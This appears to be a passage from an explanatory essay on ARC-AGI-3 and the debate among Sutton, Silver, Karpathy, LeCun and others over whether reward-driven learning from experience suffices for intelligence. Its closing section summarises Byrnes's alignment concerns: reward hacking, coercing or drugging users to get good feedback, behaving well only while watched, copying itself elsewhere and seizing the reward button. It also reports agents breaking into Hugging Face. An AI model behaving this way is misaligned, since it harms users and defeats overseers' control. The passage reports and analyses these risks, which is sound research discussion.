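The official instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This tells the agent that there is something to achieve, without specifying what. The agent never sees its score, but it does see the level number, which rises when it succeeds. Each new level is a sparse signal of success that the game's designers built in.

Suppose a game shows a blue square that the agent can move with the keys and an empty blue outline across the screen. The agent might guess that the square belongs in the outline, move it there and reach level two. It now has an example of winning and can look for what the second level has in common with the first. The agent has to guess the goal without any earlier success only on the first level, which is meant to be easy.

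An ARC-AGI-3 agent tries to discover the goal that the game's designer had in mind, rather than choosing its own. DIAYN and METRA, by contrast, let an agent develop skills that nobody asked for. People made the ARC-AGI-3 games for other people to solve, so an agent that has learned from a vast amount of human writing has a good chance of guessing the goal correctly. The leading models learn each game quickly, but not from scratch, because they have already learned from human writing and from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as R1-Zero did.

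It is harder to know how unfamiliar the games were to the newest models. The technical report suggests that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on material like the two earlier ARC tests. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. A developer could similarly generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and reward a model for winning them. High scores on hidden games rule out simple memorisation of those games, but not this kind of practice.

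The games also make it easy to experiment. An agent can restart a level at any time, and in some games it can undo a move. A wrong guess wastes a few actions and damages nothing. A physical robot could easily make 42 moves, but it might break something on the first one, and its surroundings would keep changing while it worked out the rules.

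## Whether reward and experience are enough: the dispute

The leading agents on ARC-AGI-3 had learned from a vast amount of human writing before they saw their first game. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks an agent should instead learn from its own experience from the start, guided by a reward. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubts that such an agent would ever start making progress. Yann LeCun thinks an agent learns too little from a reward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write a reward that a very capable agent could safely maximise.

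Sutton has defended two claims that people often confuse. The reward hypothesis, which he formulated in the early 2000s, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. *Reward is Enough* (2021), which he wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, makes a claim about what an agent will learn. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises it as the claim that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. Someone could accept that every goal can be expressed as a reward and still doubt that maximising reward would produce intelligence.

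### One reward, many abilities

*Reward is Enough* mainly argues that achieving a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. A squirrel that only wants food has to recognise nuts, control its limbs, remember where it buried its stores and notice when a rival is watching. A robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen would not need a separate reward for language, because understanding what people say about the meals they are about to cook would help it keep the kitchen clean.

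This shows that the skills would be useful, but not that an agent would learn them in a reasonable time. Navigation helps the cleaning robot at its 20 junctions, but random turns reach the dock only once in a million attempts. Silver and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not guarantee sample efficiency.

In 2025, Silver and Sutton turned the idea into a programme for AI research in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that the best human data will soon run out and that imitation alone is unlikely to take an agent far beyond the people it imitates. For example, an agent trained on the expert opinion of 1,000 years ago might explain physical events in theological terms, and only contact with the world could correct it. Their example of a better method is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another 100 million by practising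 with a proof checker. AlphaProof is good evidence that an agent can generate far more experience than the human data it started with, but it doesn't show that an agent can start without human data.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured outcomes. An expert who rates a cake recipe before anyone bakes it will mark down a good idea that looks odd on paper. Someone who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty, which is a measured outcome. Other possible rewards include exam results, energy use, profit and carbon dioxide levels.

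An agent trained on one such measure would make a poor general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to each user. A neural network would select which measurements to combine based on the user's request. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might be a weighted sum of sleep, steps and improvement in resting heart rate.

Suppose the network first puts all the weight on steps. The user walks much more but reports feeling exhausted, so the network moves some of the weight to sleep. The agent learns from thousands of wristband readings, while the user's occasional reports adjust its reward. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation.

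The proposal addresses one weakness of ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, which is that users gave them before they knew how the advice would turn out. But feedback on real outcomes arrives late. A user learning Spanish may take two exams a year, so the agent needs some way to learn between exams.

### OaK, Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton's OaK design is meant to provide that way. The name stands for "options and knowledge", and an option is a policy with a stopping point, such as "go to the next door and stop". An OaK agent would do all of the following continually and in parallel:

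1. Learn a policy and a value function for the main reward.
2. Invent new features that describe its situation, and rank them by usefulness.
3. Set itself a subproblem for each highly ranked feature, which is to bring that feature about without giving up too much reward.
4. Learn an option that solves each subproblem, and a model of where the option leads.
5. Plan with those models, and discard whatever proves useless.

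The cleaning robot might notice that doorways matter, practise reaching them and then plan from doorway to doorway. If there were a doorway after every fourth junction, the robot would have given itself the intermediate rewards that cut the expected number of attempts from a million to about 80. Such features are difficult to find before the robot has ever docked, because it has no reward to show which ones are useful.

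OaK also needs networks that can keep learning for years, and current ones tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. In July 2026, Sutton left Keen Technologies to work on this problem at a new company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed, who had worked on Keen's joystick-playing robot. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

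Sutton and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant updating. They therefore consider synthetic training data "a big mistake". They also say forgetting can be cured with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. BBF's periodic resets on Atari are a cruder version of the same remedy.

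Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026, it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in Europe's largest seed round (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Three of the six cofounders who joined later had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so even this team's best-known success in a complicated game did not learn from scratch. The funding will pay for a serious test of the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea is right.

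### Pre-training as "crappy evolution"

Sutton objects that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said, "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse." Patel suggested that pre-training could still give an agent a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this could work in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into methods that depend on human knowledge. His side's favourite example is AlphaZero, which was trained without human games.

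Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, answers that Go is too simple and closed for us to learn much from it about the real world. He also rejects the comparison with animals, since they don't start from nothing. A zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began with random muscle movements, as a new reinforcement learning policy does. Most of that ability comes from evolution. AI developers can't re-run evolution, but they can pre-train models on data from the internet. Karpathy calls pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a point from which reinforcement learning can work.

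Karpathy's own experience supports this. In his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described an early OpenAI project to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Agents that pressed keys at random almost never earned a reward, so they learned nothing. Developers now successfully train agents for the same kind of work, but they start with a language model.

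Patel raised a good objection to the analogy between evolution and pre-training. By his figure, evolution has to pass everything through about three gigabytes of DNA. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which would take 12,500 gigabytes to record at just one bit each. So evolution can't supply most of what an adult knows and seems to supply mainly a way of learning, whereas pre-training supplies a huge amount of knowledge directly. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pre-training also teaches a model how to learn and solve problems, and that the model's store of facts may hold it back. He would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

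Sutton also answers the problem of starting from nothing by noting that developers could train one digital agent and copy it. Every child has to learn about the world afresh, but only the first agent would have to. This makes a long and expensive start more acceptable, though it doesn't help if the first agent never earns a reward.

They also disagree about how people learn. Sutton says infants wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy, and he regards imitation and culture as a thin layer on top of trial and error. Patel counters with seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that no one could work it out alone and each generation has to copy its elders. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals never learn as language models do, since nobody operates an animal's muscles to show it the right action. But he thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor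 skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and seldom for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks people use it for intellectual tasks too.

In a long project such as founding a company, the reward may come after ten years, if ever. Sutton's explanation of how the founder can learn before then is the value function, which estimates the chance of success. If signing a large customer raises that estimate from 2% to 5%, the rise acts as an immediate reward for whatever led to it. Karpathy doesn't find this convincing. A first-time founder has no past successes from which to learn the estimate. Founders can learn from other people's companies, but then human knowledge supplies much of what Sutton attributes to experience.

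Sutton's claim that language models do not adjust when something unexpected happens looks weaker now, because they did adjust on ARC-AGI-3, though only in their context and notes, not in their weights. Patel estimates that Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but 320 kilobytes in working memory for each token it is currently reading, about 35 million times as much. Adjusting in context suits a short game, but Sutton is concerned with an agent that works for years in one company or home, where he thinks what it learns has to go into the weights.

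The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle the dispute either. Sutton accepts that a model searching for a proof has a goal, but he considers mathematics closer to planning than to finding out how the physical world behaves.

### LeCun's cake

Since 2016, LeCun has compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict what one observes is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He bases the comparison on how much information each kind of training provides. He estimates that a machine gets only a few bits from an occasional reward, between 10 and 10,000 bits from a labelled example, and millions from predicting missing parts of a video. An agent can hardly learn what a kitchen looks like from a reward of a few bits, such as R1-Zero's right-or-wrong reward.

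In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed an agent that learns a world model mainly by observation. It plans by searching for actions whose predicted results have a low cost, as V-JEPA 2-AC does with its goal image. In later talks, he has advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of such planning, except to correct the world model or the cost estimate when a plan fails. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models.

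Patel put a similar objection to Sutton, asking how a reward could carry all the detail that a new employee picks up at work. Sutton said that it doesn't have to: "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." His agent also learns a world model by seeing what follows from its actions, and the reward is a small but crucial part of that model. The information argument therefore doesn't apply to Sutton's agent, though it works against one that learns everything from its reward.

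### When is prediction error a reward?

Some of this dispute is about what the words "goal" and "reward" mean. Patel said that language models have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. Patel's description works mathematically. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 25%, one can call log 0.25 its reward and say that training maximises the reward. But if every training score counts as a reward, "reward is enough" means little more than that training works.

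In pre-training, the model sees the correct token, while a reward only scores the token it chose. An agent can also change what it will have to predict. A cleaning robot rewarded for accurate prediction could face a blank wall all day, and one rewarded for surprise could sit in front of a flickering television. A model that passively reads text can do neither. Sutton would add a reward for increasing the agent's understanding. This avoids both problems if only improvement is rewarded, because the robot can't keep getting better at predicting a blank wall or random flicker.

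LeCun's "cost" is also close to Sutton's "reward", since minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. The practical difference is that LeCun's agent can calculate the cost of an imagined result and work out which change would lower it, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives its reward from outside, and only after it has acted.

"Human data" and "experience" overlap. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience. They also allow rewards based on human feedback. An agent that chose to browse a library would also be learning from experience. Pre-training differs because it trains the model to produce the text it sees, whereas a person can read a bad argument without being trained to repeat it.

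Setting aside these verbal disputes, the two sides make different predictions. Sutton expects agents that start without human data to overtake those that start with it. Karpathy expects them to stall at the start in any environment much messier than Go. LeCun expects an agent to learn most of what it needs from passive video before it acts, while Sutton wants it to learn its model of the world from its own actions. The results so far favour starting with human data, as R1-Zero and π∗0.6 did, but nobody has yet tried Sutton's approach with comparable resources.

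### Goals that don't fit a reward

The reward hypothesis has attracted mathematicians because it is precise enough to test. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, cannot express some tasks. Two of their co-authors, Precup and Singh, had just helped write *Reward is Enough*.

For example, the cleaning robot alternates between corridors A and B, and in each it can keep left or right. Its owners want it to keep to the same side in both, so that people know what to expect, but they don't mind which side. They therefore want left–left and right–right each to score higher than both left–right and right–left.

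- Left–left beats left–right only if keeping left pays more than keeping right in corridor B.
- Right–right beats right–left only if keeping right pays more than keeping left in corridor B.

These can't both be true, so no such reward exists. The problem disappears if the robot's description of its situation includes the side it last used, because the designers can then give it a reward of 1 whenever it uses the same side again. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task or shows that none exists.

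Defenders of the hypothesis can therefore usually save it by adding memory, but memory makes learning harder. Remembering one turn doubles the number of situations the robot has to tell apart, and remembering 20 multiplies it by about a million.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a set of preferences fits a reward. Four of their conditions are the standard ones for maximising expected utility, which economists have used since the 1940s. The preferences must rank every pair of options, contain no cycles, never treat one outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third possibility. The fifth condition concerns time. It makes it possible to write the value of a step t followed by a future h as

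u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

so the first step can't reverse the ranking of what comes after it. A diner who wants fish tomorrow only if today's meal was meat breaks this rule, unless the description of tomorrow includes today's meal.

Preferences about fairness can violate the other conditions. Suppose a parent has one sweet and two children, and would be equally happy for either child to have it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. If giving the sweet to either child is worth 5, the coin toss is also worth 5 on average, so no reward based on the outcome alone can make the toss better. A reward that also depends on how the parent decided could. Many ordinary goals therefore meet the conditions under which the hypothesis is true, but others meet them only when the situation is described in more detail.

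Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that an agent should keep a separate number for each aim, partly because a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Suppose three treatments score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for two organs, and a patient needs both organs. If the weights add up to 1, then whatever they are, one of the extreme treatments scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores 4.

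A single reward still works in this example if it is the lower of the two scores, because the balanced treatment then gets 4 and the others get 0. Vamplew and colleagues' stronger argument is a practical one, that someone has to choose the formula before training, and if it is wrong, the agent has learned only to maximise the wrong total. Keeping the aims separate, which Knox and colleagues also suggested for driving, avoids this and lets people see what the agent is trading away. This is why Vamplew and colleagues consider a single reward too risky for a very capable agent.

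### A "snake pit" of rewards

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, goes further and argues that every reward in Silver and Sutton's scheme would be dangerous, whether it is for improving a user's fitness, teaching them Spanish or anything else they request. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will learn mainly from experience.

A capable agent rewarded for steps counted on a wristband could attach the wristband to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent has a reason to pressure the user into making it positive. Silver said in a podcast that an agent told to make paperclips would change course as soon as it detected human distress, though he added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that an agent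 could also reduce signs of distress by drugging or threatening people.

He thinks the adjustable weights don't help. If the network chooses among mixtures of 100 measurements and every mixture leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, the network has no safe mixture to choose.

Developers usually fix reward hacking by changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to make companies a lot of money, until an agent can plan well enough to treat the fix as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while people are watching, and might copy itself elsewhere.

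Byrnes also thinks today's language models are misleadingly reassuring. They are mostly kind because they imitate people, who are mostly kind. An agent that learned only from rewards would understand what people want without caring about it, unless its reward made it care. Human brains seem to have such a reward, since most people value friendship and fairness for their own sake, but nobody knows how it works. Byrnes is trying to find out, and thinks a safe reward probably exists.

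Commenters on his essay raised several objections:

- **Reward hacking might limit capability too.** An agent that learns to write papers that only look good will not become a great scientist, so developers may have to solve the problem before AI becomes dangerous. Byrnes replied that people could simply wait before giving the reward. An owner could ask an agent to earn $1 billion, check the bank account and only then press a reward button. This would produce useful work until the agent became able to seize the button.
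- **Early training might teach the agent not to coerce people.** It would try this while still weak and receive bad feedback. Byrnes compared this to expecting AlphaZero never to sacrifice its queen because losing it was usually bad early in training. A good learner keeps discovering exceptions.
- **The agent might learn a goal that differs from its reward.** People avoid addictive drugs that they know they would enjoy, so maximising reward isn't inevitable. Byrnes agrees, but thinks that an agent that keeps learning will usually correct such differences, except when it takes an irreversible step or avoids the experience that would change its mind.
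- **People could control an agent without trusting it.** They could limit its actions, reset its memory and use it to research better methods. Byrnes doubts that people could judge the results, since experts have disagreed for years about which arguments in this field are sound.

Events since then support part of his argument. Anthropic's deliberately trained "reward seeker" and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models that had first learned by imitating people, and this did not prevent reward hacking. But people discovered both cases and could respond, which fits both Byrnes's forecast for this stage and the more hopeful view that developers can keep correcting their mistakes. The two views differ about what happens once an agent can reliably hide what it is doing.
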